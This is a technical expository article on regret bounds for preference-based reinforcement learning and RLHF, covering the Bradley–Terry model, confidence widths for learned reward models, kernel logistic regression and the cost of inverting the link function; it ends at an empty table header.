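# Regret guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning with a learned reward model

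## Learning from comparisons, and how regret is counted

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from comparisons between pieces of behaviour instead of from a numerical score. A person looks at two attempts at a task and says which is better. The agent fits a reward model to these choices. This model is a function that gives a number to each situation and action, and the agent then acts to collect as much of the modelled reward as it can. Roboticists use the approach where a good score is hard to write down. It is also a standard stage in training large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A regret guarantee is a theorem that limits how much the agent loses, over the whole course of its learning, compared with an agent that knew the best behaviour from the start.

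### Trajectories, returns and the Bradley–Terry model

The setting is an episodic Markov decision process, where each episode has H steps and H is called the horizon. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) that it does not see, and moves to a random next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. They are called the dynamics, and the agent usually has to learn them as well. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, and the return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. The value V(π) of a policy π is its average return over the trajectories it can produce, and the best policy has the highest value, V⋆.

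What the agent does see is labels. Nearly all of the theory treats a label as the toss of a biased coin, where the bias depends on the difference between the two returns:

P(τ beats τ′) = σ(R(τ) − R(τ′))

Here σ is the link function, which never decreases and equals one half when the returns are equal. The usual choice is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If one trajectory has return 3 and the other 2, the person picks the better one with probability σ(1), about 0.73. A gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. At that end of the curve, a large change in return barely changes the probability, and the inverse-slope constant κ measures how much this flatness hinders learning.

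Returns of 103 and 102 would also give a preference probability of 0.73. Comparisons therefore determine returns only up to an additive constant, as Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. The constant doesn't affect regret, because regret is a difference between returns and the constant cancels. The scale of the rewards does affect regret, and comparisons can't determine it if the judge's noise level is unknown, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves every preference probability unchanged. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, therefore state regret in terms of a proxy reward that would generate the same preferences as the true one, so a regret of 50 in their theorem means 50 units of the proxy reward.

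### Acting, comparing, fitting, acting again

In each round of learning, the agent uses its current models to choose a policy and runs it for an episode. A judge compares the resulting trajectory with another one and returns a one-bit label. The agent then refits the reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the labels so far most probable, and plans again with the new model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fitting step is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' features.

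The published algorithms differ in where the second trajectory comes from. Shi and colleagues run a fixed reference policy alongside the learner, for instance a pretrained model or a controller already known to be safe. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) the comparison partner is the policy from the round before. UBP2 keeps a store of past trajectories, picks pairs of segments from it for the judge to compare, and stops asking once a labelling budget runs out. (The judge in its experiments is a program that reads the environment's true reward.)

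However the pair arises, the bit compares whole trajectories and carries no direct information about which of the H steps made the difference. The learner has to infer this by fitting the reward model to many overlapping comparisons, which is known as the credit assignment problem. The problem is solvable in principle. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove that one bit per round is enough to approach the best policy in the class of environments they study.

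### Uncertainty that data can remove

A judge who picks the worse trajectory 27% of the time will go on doing so however many labels the agent collects. Epistemic uncertainty is the other sort, the sort that comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. The theory needs a number for it at every input, and kernel models are a convenient way to get one. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two inputs z and z′ are, where an input is typically a state together with an action. The kernel defines a class of functions (an RKHS, for reproducing kernel Hilbert space) with a norm that is larger for more complicated functions. A Gaussian process uses the same kernel in another way. It treats the unknown function as a random draw in which similar inputs have similar values. After noisy observations y at some inputs, its estimate at a new input z and the remaining variance there are

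mean(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(z)

where K holds the similarities among the past inputs, k(z) holds their similarities to z, and λ stands for the noise. Take a single observation, with k(z, z) = 1 and λ = 0.1. The variance at the observed input falls from 1 to 0.09. At an input with similarity 0.5 it falls only to 0.77, and at an input with similarity zero it stays at 1. The observed value y does not appear in the variance at all, so the agent can tell before it acts where an observation would teach it most. Multiplied by a suitable factor, the square root of the variance becomes a confidence width, the largest error that the data still allow at z.

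These formulas assume numerical observations of the function itself. Preferences give only binary information about sums of rewards, so Pavlovic and colleagues fit the reward with a kernel version of logistic regression. Practical systems tend to drop the Gaussian process. UBP2's theorem is about Gaussian processes, but its implementation trains an ensemble of neural networks and estimates uncertainty from how much their predictions differ.

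### Four ways to count regret

The plainest definition charges the agent for one policy per episode:

Regret(N) = Σₙ (V⋆ − V(πₙ)), summed over episodes n = 1 to N

*Human-in-the-loop* (2022) uses it in this form. Nabail and colleagues use a discounted version, which sums over infinitely many steps and multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

A comparison needs two trajectories, and the second has consequences too. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, and Pavlovic and colleagues therefore count the average shortfall of the two policies compared, V⋆ − (V(π) + V(π′))/2, as the regret for the round. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count the sum of the two shortfalls. Suppose the best policy has value 10 and the agent compares policies with values 9 and 6. The regret for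 the round is 1 if only the first policy counts, 2.5 with the average and 5 with the sum.

Averaging the two policies' regrets instead of summing them changes the result only by a factor of two, but leaving out the second policy can change how regret grows. An agent that always compared a near-perfect policy with the same bad one would have very little regret under the first definition, which counts only the near-perfect policy, while its average regret would grow in proportion to N. To keep average regret low, both policies have to approach the best one. This makes learning harder because, as Novoseller and colleagues observe, the agent incurs regret on each trajectory but learns only from the difference between the two. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* reuses the previous round's policy as the partner, so each policy is counted twice and the total is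 twice the one-policy regret.

Shi and colleagues define regret using preference probability instead of return. For a policy π, let L(π) be the probability that a trajectory from π beats one from the fixed reference policy, averaged over the trajectories of both. Regret is the sum of L⋆ − L(πₙ) over episodes n, where L⋆ is the highest value of L for any policy. Running the reference policy adds nothing to the regret, and each episode adds at most 1. This definition also stays close to what the labels measure, so the proof does not have to convert probabilities back into rewards.

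The drawback is that the best policy under L can differ from the best policy under V. Suppose the reference always has return 0, policy A has return 10 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and policy B always has return 2. A has the higher value, 5 against 2. But under the Bradley–Terry model A beats the reference with probability 0.75 and B does so with probability 0.88, so an agent with low regret in L ends up with B. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give a starker example with a judge who never errs. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise has ten times the value of a policy that always earns 0.01, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. They also show that such a judge's preferences between policies can form a cycle, which they rule out by assuming that the better policy's winning margin is at least proportional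 to its lead in value.

Pacchiano and colleagues also define preference regret relative to the best policy, but they apply σ to the difference between the two policies' average scores instead of averaging σ over trajectories. Under their definition, the policy with the highest average return is also the most preferred. When trajectory features and reward weights have norm at most 1, they prove that preference regret is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times the regret in return, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other up to a constant factor. If σ is averaged over trajectories instead, the most preferred policy may not be the one with the highest average return.

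Bayesian regret is the expected regret over environments drawn from a prior distribution, so an algorithm with a good bound can still do badly in particular environments, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. A worst-case bound holds for every environment in the class, typically with high probability. For kernel models, which have both kinds of bound, *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) contrasts Bayesian bounds for its own setting with worst-case bounds, which assume the dynamics are a fixed function of bounded norm. The two assumptions are not interchangeable, because a random draw from a Gaussian process almost surely lies outside the function class of its own kernel.

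### What √N regret promises

Suppose a theorem gives regret of at most 10√N after N episodes. After 100 episodes the total loss is at most 100, or 1 per episode. After 10,000 episodes it is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per episode. The total may keep growing, but the average loss is at most 10/√N, which tends to zero. A policy picked at random from the N deployed policies has an expected shortfall equal to the average loss. Sublinear regret means convergence to the best policy in this sense, but it does not guarantee that the last policy is a good one.

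Sublinear regret alone is also a weak guarantee. Regret that grows as N^0.95 is sublinear, but halving the average regret per episode then takes about a million times as many episodes, compared with four times as many when regret grows as √N.

A reward model that predicts the judge's choices well can still lead to high regret, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They study a fixed set of n comparisons and a reward with d unknown weights. The maximum-likelihood fit converges with an error of order √(d/n), but their error measure weights each direction in feature space by how well the comparisons cover it. An action that hardly ever appears in the data therefore contributes almost nothing to that error, however wrong its estimated reward is. A greedy policy picks the action with the highest estimate,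 so one large overestimate can make it choose a bad action. They construct a case with four actions in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. Lowering each action's estimated reward in proportion to its uncertainty reduces the loss to order 1/√n.

An agent that gathers its own data can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it and submitting the result for comparison, but gathering new data does not guarantee this correction. In an experiment in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), the learner completed 50 rounds of sampling ten trajectories from its latest policy, labelling new pairs and refitting the reward model. The reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly on the true reward. A regret proof therefore has to control the reward model's error on the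 trajectories the agent is about to generate, so the rule for choosing policies matters as much as the fit. The reward model may remain wrong about behaviour that no sensible policy would produce.

### The first guarantees

Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling was the first algorithm for preference-based reinforcement learning with a regret guarantee. It keeps one probability distribution over the dynamics and another over the rewards. In each round it draws two independent samples from them, computes the best policy for each sample, runs both policies, and updates the distributions with the observed transitions and the single preference label. The algorithm explores because the sampled policies vary a lot when the distributions are wide. As data accumulate, the distributions narrow and it explores less.

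Its Bayesian regret grows as S√(2ANH log A) for S states, A actions and N rounds, as restated in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The proof assumes a linear link function, under which the preference probability rises linearly with the difference in return. The rate is also asymptotic. It holds in the limit after the estimated dynamics have converged, with no bound on how long that takes. Xu and colleagues objected in 2020 that convergence could take time exponential in the horizon.

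Their own paper gave the first finite-time guarantees, though for a different quantity: the number of environment steps and comparisons needed to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. It uses an artificial reward to steer the agent to each state in turn, and has the judge compare trajectories that begin with different actions there. The number of comparisons is of order H²SA/ε², up to a logarithmic factor. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that is 800,000 comparisons before any constants. The bound is useful for showing how the number of comparisons scales, but this is far too many to label in practice.

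Such a result implies only a weak regret bound. The agent could explore until it has its ε-optimal policy and then stick with it. Exploration takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps, and the agent then loses at most ε in each remaining episode. The best choice of ε gives regret of order N^(3/4). In 2021 Pacchiano and colleagues proved a finite-time regret bound of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, for the logistic link.

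A proof of a guarantee like theirs, for an agent that acts on a learned reward model, has five things to do:

1. Bound the error of the predicted preference probabilities, given the comparisons so far.
2. Undo the link function, to turn that into a bound on the error in reward.
3. Choose policies in such a way that the reward error bounds the regret of a single episode.
4. Add the error that comes from planning with learned dynamics.
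5. Sum over the N episodes and show that the total grows more slowly than N, which depends on how rich a class of rewards and dynamics the agent has to consider.

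## Bounding the error of predicted preferences

A fitted reward model predicts a preference probability for any two trajectories, including pairs that nobody has compared. Let P(τ, τ′) be the true probability that τ beats τ′, and let P̂ₙ(τ, τ′) be the prediction in episode n. A regret proof needs a bound on the gap between the two, and the agent must be able to compute this bound without knowing P.

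### What a well-calibrated model guarantees

A preference model is well calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|P(τ, τ′) − P̂ₙ(τ, τ′)| ≤ βₙ · wₙ(τ, τ′)

for all pairs of trajectories and all episodes at once. The product on the right is the confidence width. Its factor wₙ depends on the pair and is small for pairs that resemble earlier comparisons. In a kernel model it is the square root of the Gaussian-process variance. (Most papers write it as σ, the letter that also stands for the link function.) The multiplier βₙ is a single number for all pairs. It has to be larger when the class of possible reward functions is richer, when the labels are noisier, or when δ is smaller.

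The definition requires the inequality to hold for all pairs and episodes at once, with probability 1 − δ, because a separate guarantee for each pair would be too weak. If the inequality held with probability 0.95 for each pair separately, it could fail for 50,000 of a million pairs on average, and an agent that looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted return would be quite likely to choose one from those pairs.

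*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) assumes the same condition for a model of the dynamics. The UBP2 guarantee also assumes the condition. The paper notes that without it, a model's epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. Kernel models satisfy the condition if the true function has a bounded norm in a known kernel class. For neural networks, the paper mentions recalibrating the one-step predictions, but this corrects the stated uncertainty on average over some set of data, which is weaker than a bound at every input.

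### Frequency calibration

Forecasters use the word "calibrated" in a different sense. A forecaster is frequency calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicted a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A preference model is frequency calibrated if, for every p, the first trajectory wins a fraction p of the comparisons in which the model gives it probability p of winning.

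If an experimenter shuffles the order of each pair, the first trajectory will win half of the comparisons. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly frequency calibrated on these data. But a reward function produces these predictions only if it gives every trajectory the same return, so the agent learns nothing about what to do. If the true probabilities are 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.1 for the rest, the prediction is wrong by 0.4 on every pair. The model could still count as well calibrated if its confidence widths were at least 0.4 everywhere, but widths that large, though valid, would be of little use.

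Conversely, a model can stay within its stated error without being frequency calibrated. If it predicts 0.6 with a width of 0.15 for pairs whose true probability is 0.7, every prediction is within the stated error, but the events it rates at 60% happen 70% of the time. Frequency calibration is also an average over the pairs in the data, and the agent keeps changing which pairs come up as it learns.

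### Data that the agent chose itself

Textbook confidence intervals assume that the experimenter fixed the sample size and the inputs before seeing any results. A learning agent chooses each new comparison based on earlier labels, which can bias even a simple average. Suppose each comparison independently favors a trajectory over some reference with probability 1/2. The agent compares the two once, and compares them again only if the trajectory won. The recorded win rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is therefore 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5.

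The confidence intervals must also hold in all episodes simultaneously, because a regret bound sums over them. A 95% interval for a fixed number of comparisons has a 5% chance of missing the true value at that number. If the agent keeps recomputing the interval after every comparison forever, the interval will eventually miss the true value with probability one.

The usual remedy relies on the label noise having mean zero given everything that happened before the label, however the agent chose the pair. The noise is εₙ = oₙ − P(τₙ, τ′ₙ), where the label oₙ is 1 if the first trajectory wins and 0 otherwise, and P(τₙ, τ′ₙ) is the true probability that it wins. From this noise one can build a non-negative process whose expected value never exceeds 1, even if one stops it at a random time that depends on the data. By Markov's inequality, the process is above 1/δ at the stopping time with probability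 at most δ. The proof stops the process in the first episode where the error bound fails, if there is one. The process would then be above 1/δ, so the probability that the bound ever fails is at most δ. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove their bound for kernel models with a similar argument.

One can also design the algorithm to avoid the problem. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) studies a bandit problem, with a single decision per episode, in which a judge compares two actions. The algorithm works in rounds, and within a round it always compares the pair with the largest wₙ, which depends on the past inputs but not on the past labels. At the end of the round, it fits a model to that round's data alone and discards the actions that are unlikely to be the best. The labels used in a fit therefore do not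 affect which comparisons enter it, so an ordinary concentration inequality applies. The drawback is that the algorithm cannot use a round's labels to choose comparisons until the round is over.

The inequality covers one fixed pair of trajectories, and covering many pairs means dividing δ among them. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, the width grows slowly with the number of pairs. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are at most 80¹⁰ trajectories and 80²⁰ ordered pairs. Dividing δ = 0.05 among all these pairs raises the term ln(2/δ) from 3.7 to 91. The part of the width that comes from noise grows as the square root of this term, so it increases about fivefold.

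### Logistic regression and the confidence ellipsoid

The simplest construction assumes that the return is a weighted sum of d known trajectory features, R(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), θ⋆⟩, with unknown weights θ⋆ of length at most W. Write xᵢ = φ(τᵢ) − φ(τ′ᵢ) for the feature difference in comparison i. Pacchiano and colleagues fit the weights by minimising the regularised logistic loss

−Σᵢ [oᵢ log σ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩) + (1 − oᵢ) log(1 − σ(⟨xᵢ, θ⟩))] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

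and, if the result is longer than W, they project it back into the allowed set. They record which directions the comparisons have covered in the matrix

Vₙ = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

where κ is the inverse-slope constant, the largest value of one over the slope of the link function. Their result, which they take from the literature on logistic bandits, is that with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights lie in the ellipsoid

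‖θ − θ̂ₙ‖_Vₙ ≤ 2κβₙ, with βₙ = √λ·W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + n/(κλd)))

in all episodes, for trajectory features of length at most 1. The norm on the left is the square root of (θ − θ̂ₙ)ᵀVₙ(θ − θ̂ₙ). The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many comparisons have covered and long in the others.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at its minimum. It follows that the gradient terms at the fitted weights and at the true weights differ by Σᵢ εᵢxᵢ, the accumulated label noise, minus λθ⋆, which comes from the regulariser. The self-normalised inequality bounds the noise relative to Vₙ, which gives the square root in βₙ, and the regulariser term gives √λ·W. The proof then converts this bound on gradients into a bound on weights by dividing by the slope of the link function. The slope is at least 1/κ, so this step introduces a factor of κ. The factor of 2 comes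 from the projection.

For a new pair with feature difference x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error in the return difference by 2κβₙ‖x‖, where the norm is now taken with respect to Vₙ⁻¹. The slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4, so this bound implies that the error in the predicted preference probability is at most (κ/2)βₙ‖x‖.

The constants in the bound are large. With d = 10, W = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, return differences can be as large as 2, which makes κ about 9.5. If the comparisons have unit length and cover all ten directions evenly, the bound on the error of a predicted probability is 3.7 after 1,000 comparisons, which is useless because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. After ten million comparisons, the bound is 0.08. The formula shows how the error scales with d and n, but it isn't a forecast of how many labels a real system needs.

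### Version spaces

A version space works for any class of functions, whereas an ellipsoid requires linear features. The version space is the set of functions in the class that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Its width at a pair is the largest difference between any two of its functions at that pair.

*Human-in-the-loop* applies this to preference probabilities directly. *Human-in-the-loop* takes a class of functions f(τ, τ′) with values between 0 and 1 that satisfy f(τ, τ′) + f(τ′, τ) = 1, and fits f̂ₙ by least squares, minimising Σᵢ (f(τᵢ, τ′ᵢ) − oᵢ)². The version space contains every f in the class with

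Σᵢ (f̂ₙ(τᵢ, τ′ᵢ) − f(τᵢ, τ′ᵢ))² ≤ β, where β = 8 log(2N·𝒩/δ)

and 𝒩 is the covering number of the class, roughly the number of functions that one can tell apart at resolution 1/N. If the true P is in the set, the prediction at any pair is wrong by at most the width there. In this construction β sets the size of the version space, so the width needs no further multiplier. The link function does not appear either. A judge whose preferences don't come from any reward function at all can still fit the theory, as long as P belongs to the class and some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other.

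Why should the true P be in the set? The fitted f̂ₙ has a squared loss no larger than that of P. Expanding the squares turns this into

Σᵢ (f̂ₙ − P)² ≤ 2 Σᵢ εᵢ (f̂ₙ − P)

with both functions evaluated at the i-th pair. Call the left side D. For one fixed function in place of f̂ₙ, the right side is a weighted sum of mean-zero noise and is rarely larger than a multiple of √(D log(1/δ)). An inequality of the form D ≤ c√(D log(1/δ)) implies D ≤ c² log(1/δ). But f̂ₙ depends on the labels, so the proof has to make the claim for all functions in the class together. Dividing δ among 𝒩 representative functions does this, and it puts log 𝒩 into β.

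For a class of a million functions, with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 195. The version space can then include functions whose root-mean-square difference from the fit over past comparisons is as large as 0.44, so a thousand labels exclude very little. With N = 100,000, β grows only to 232, and the largest such difference falls to 0.05.

Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) measure fit by likelihood instead. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they keep every reward function whose average log-likelihood on the labels is within β of the maximum. The width at a pair is the largest difference between the preference probabilities that two such reward functions imply. Their β is c·log(𝒩/δ)/n, where 𝒩 is now a bracketing number, a close relative of the covering number. The theorem does not specify the constant c, so in practice the user has to choose β. The analysis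 also assumes that the agent can find the maximum-likelihood fit and the largest disagreement exactly, neither of which is realistic for a neural network.

For functions linear in the features, the least-squares version space is an ellipsoid. Its width at x is 2√β times the norm of x with respect to the inverse of Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, so the same pairs are uncertain under both constructions.

### The Chowdhury–Gopalan width

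Kernel models cover nonlinear rewards and still have an explicit width. The standard result is for numerical observations yᵢ = f(zᵢ) + noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs z and all n at once,

|f(z) − meanₙ(z)| ≤ (B + R√(2(Γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) · wₙ(z)

meanₙ and wₙ are the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian process after n observations, with the regularisation λ just above 1. B is an upper limit, known in advance, on the kernel norm of f. The noise is R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. This R is unrelated to the return R(τ). Γₙ is the maximum information gain, the most that n observations could reveal about f. The bound is a worst-case bound for a fixed f, and the Gaussian process is used only to compute the estimate.

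The two terms in the bracket correspond to two sources of error. Regularisation pulls the estimate towards zero, which adds at most B·wₙ(z) to the error. The noise adds at most wₙ(z) times the size of the accumulated noise relative to the data. The known finite-dimensional bound on that size depends on the number of features, which is infinite for most kernels. Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound uses ½ log det(I + K) instead, where K is the matrix of similarities among the past inputs. This quantity is never more than Γₙ.

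An earlier algorithm, GP-UCB, which picks the input with the highest upper confidence bound, used the multiplier √(2B² + 300Γ ln³(n/δ)). For B = 1, Γ = 5, n = 100, δ = 0.05 and noise between −1 and 1, this multiplier is about 810, while the newer bracket is 5.2. However, *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) observes that the change improved the regret bounds only by logarithmic factors, and that GP-UCB still had no sublinear guarantee for certain kernels.

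Preference labels cannot be used directly in this formula to estimate the reward, because a label is a noisy observation of P(τ, τ′) and not of the reward. The noise does meet the theorem's condition, since a label lies between 0 and 1 and its deviation from P is therefore sub-Gaussian with R = 1/2. The theorem would apply if P had a small norm in the kernel class, and some earlier papers assumed this of both the reward and P. *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, by Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, argues that such a model ignores the fact that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and needs more samples as a result. If the agent instead fits the reward by logistic loss, the theorem does not apply, because its proof relies on an estimate that is linear in the observations. The input is also a pair, so one needs a kernel that measures how similar two pairs are.

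### Kernel logistic regression

Pásztor and colleagues deal with the pairs first. From a kernel k on single inputs they build a dueling kernel on pairs:

k_D((a, a′), (b, b′)) = k(a, b) + k(a′, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(a′, b)

If f is the reward, the difference h(a, a′) = f(a) − f(a′) belongs to the class of k_D and has the same norm as f, provided a condition on the kernel fixes the additive constant in f. Learning from preferences is then ordinary logistic classification with the kernel k_D. The paper treats single actions. For trajectories, whose return is a sum over steps, one sums k over all pairs of steps, one from each trajectory. The regression of Pavlovic and colleagues effectively does this. A trajectory's similarity to itself can then reach H², so results that assume k ≤ 1 need rescaling.

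The loss is the logistic loss from before with h(aᵢ, a′ᵢ) in place of ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ and the kernel norm of h in the penalty. Although h ranges over an infinite-dimensional class, the minimiser hₙ is always a weighted sum of n terms, one per past comparison, so the computer only has to find n numbers by convex optimisation. The width has the factors

wₙ(z)² = k_D(z, z) − k_D(z)ᵀ (K_D + λκI)⁻¹ k_D(z)

βₙ = 4LB + 2L√((2κ/λ)(Γₙ + log(1/δ)))

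where z is a pair, k_D(z) lists its similarities to the past pairs, K_D holds the similarities among those, and L is the largest slope of the link function, 1/4 for the logistic curve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error |σ(h(z)) − σ(hₙ(z))| is at most βₙwₙ(z) for all pairs and all n. This is exactly the definition of a well-calibrated preference model, proved instead of assumed.

The formula for wₙ is the one for numerical observations with λκ in place of λ. Since κ is at least 4 for the logistic curve, a binary label reduces the uncertainty less than a numerical observation would. As in the proof for the ellipsoid, we start from a zero gradient, apply the noise bound, and convert the result back to predictions. For a linear kernel, wₙ equals √(κλ) times the norm of x with respect to Vₙ⁻¹, so the noise parts of the two bounds are the same up to constants, with Γₙ replacing d log n.

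Kayal and colleagues bound the error for one fixed pair when the comparisons are chosen independently of the labels. Their bound uses the same wₙ, with β = L(B + ½√((2κ/λ) log(2/δ))). This β does not depend on the information gain, so the width is smaller by a factor of order √Γₙ.

The logistic fit also helps in practice. Pásztor and colleagues ran one optimistic algorithm with four kinds of confidence set on the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local optima. Each label was binary, with a probability that depended on the function's value at a single chosen point. Their own sets, which use the logistic fit, gave the lowest regret. Sets from kernel least squares came closest, and their widths were computed in a similar way, so the advantage seems to come from the better estimate. A logistic model with a linear reward accumulated regret at a constant rate however much data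 it had, because the Ackley function isn't linear and confidence widths are reliable only if the model class contains the true function.

All these formulas contain κ because they combine the smallest slope of the link function with the largest noise, although the two never occur at the same pair. For the logistic curve, the slope is P(1 − P), which is also the variance of the label. Where the curve is flat, one option nearly always wins, so the labels have almost no noise. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) uses this by weighting each observation by its variance, which avoids κ as a multiplicative factor. An earlier variance-weighted inequality depended on the number of features and so gave no useful bound for infinite-dimensional kernels. The paper proves a version that does not depend on that number.

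### How fast a width shrinks

Suppose the agent repeatedly compares the same two trajectories, whose returns differ by at most 1. Let the dueling kernel of the pair with itself be 1, and let B = 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. Then κ = e + 2 + 1/e, about 5.1, and the formulas reduce to wₙ² = κ/(n + κ) and Γₙ = ½ ln(1 + n/κ). For comparison, the last column gives the Hoeffding interval for a win rate, which holds for one value of n fixed in advance.

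| Comparisons n | wₙ | βₙ, Pásztor and colleagues | Width, all n at once | Width, Kayal and colleagues | Width, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 4.39 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 4.79 | 0.34 | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 5.15 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0071 | 5.49 | 0.039 | 0.0072 | 0.0043 |

Increasing the data from 100 to 10,000 comparisons divides wₙ by almost ten but the full width by only about eight, because βₙ grows with the information gain. The bound that holds for all n reaches 0.12 at 10,000 comparisons, while the bound for a fixed n reaches it in fewer than 400. Part of that gap arises because the first bound allows the agent to look at the labels as it goes, and part comes from loose constants.

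These comparisons reduce wₙ only slightly for other pairs. If a second pair has k_D equal to 1 with itself and 0.5 with the first, its wₙ starts at 1 and never falls below 0.86, however often the agent repeats the first comparison.

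## Turning preference error into reward error

A confidence width limits the error in a preference probability, but regret counts lost return, so the proof has to undo the link function. Let Δ = R(τ) − R(τ′) be the true difference in return between two trajectories. Let Δ̂ be the difference under the fitted reward model, so that P = σ(Δ) and P̂ = σ(Δ̂). By the mean value theorem, some point c between Δ and Δ̂ satisfies

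P̂ − P = σ′(c) · (Δ̂ − Δ)

where σ′ is the slope of the link function. Dividing by the slope gives

|Δ̂ − Δ| = |P̂ − P| / σ′(c) ≤ κ · |P̂ − P|

since κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible return differences. The point c is certain to lie in that range only if Δ̂ does too. The agent therefore has to restrict its fitted rewards, as Pacchiano and colleagues do when they project the weights back into the allowed set.

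### The slope of the link function

Converting a preference error into a reward error requires a lower bound on the slope of the link function. An upper bound L makes the link function Lipschitz continuous and gives |P̂ − P| ≤ L · |Δ̂ − Δ|, which only bounds the preference error in terms of the reward error. For example, a judge who tosses a fair coin whatever the trajectories has a link function with L = 0, and nobody could learn a reward from such labels. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) explicitly assumes a lower bound α, which is 1/κ.

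For the logistic curve, the inverse slope at a return difference x is 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ.

| Return difference | Preference probability | Slope | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

Suppose the agent knows a preference probability to within 0.005. If its estimate is 0.5, the return difference lies between −0.02 and 0.02, an interval 0.04 wide, but if its estimate is 0.99, the difference lies between 4.18 and 5.29, an interval 1.1 wide. If the true difference is 10, the probability interval extends past 1, so the agent learns only that the difference is at least about 5.3. The judge picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons at that difference, and until it does, the labels are the same as they would be for a difference of 20.

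These intervals come from inverting the two ends of the band, which an implementation can do directly. The bound with κ is looser. If return differences can be as large as 5, it turns a preference-probability error of 0.005 into a reward error of 0.75 everywhere, including near probability 0.5, where the true figure is 0.02. Proofs use κ because a single constant can be factored out of a sum over episodes.

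Even a small κ makes the reward error much larger than the preference error. After 10,000 comparisons, the bound of Pásztor and colleagues gave a width of 0.12. With κ at 5.1, that width becomes a reward error of 0.61, while the return difference is at most 1.

With linear features, the proof can skip the conversion from preference error to reward error, because the confidence ellipsoid already bounds the error in a return difference by 2κβₙ‖x‖. Converting this bound to one on preference probabilities and back multiplies it by κ/4, which is 2.4 when returns differ by up to 2 and 5,500 when they differ by up to 10.

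A long horizon makes κ large. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, returns can differ by as much as H, so κ is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) replaces H with r_max, the largest return a trajectory can have, which lowers κ if most steps earn no reward. (The paper's formula for κ has 2r_max in the exponent, but its definition, which covers return differences up to r_max, gives r_max.) The paper's method needs a number of labels proportional to κ²d²/ε² to find a policy within ε of the best, where d is the number of features per step. For r_max = 10, κ² is almost 500 million.

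### What comparisons leave undetermined

Some errors in the reward don't affect the preference probabilities, so no amount of data removes them. One is a constant added to every return. Another is a set of changes to the rewards of single steps that cancel along every trajectory. For example, suppose an agent first goes to room A or room B, and there picks action x or y. Adding 1 to the reward for entering room A and subtracting 1 from the reward for each action there leaves every return unchanged.

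| Trajectory | True rewards | Learned rewards | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
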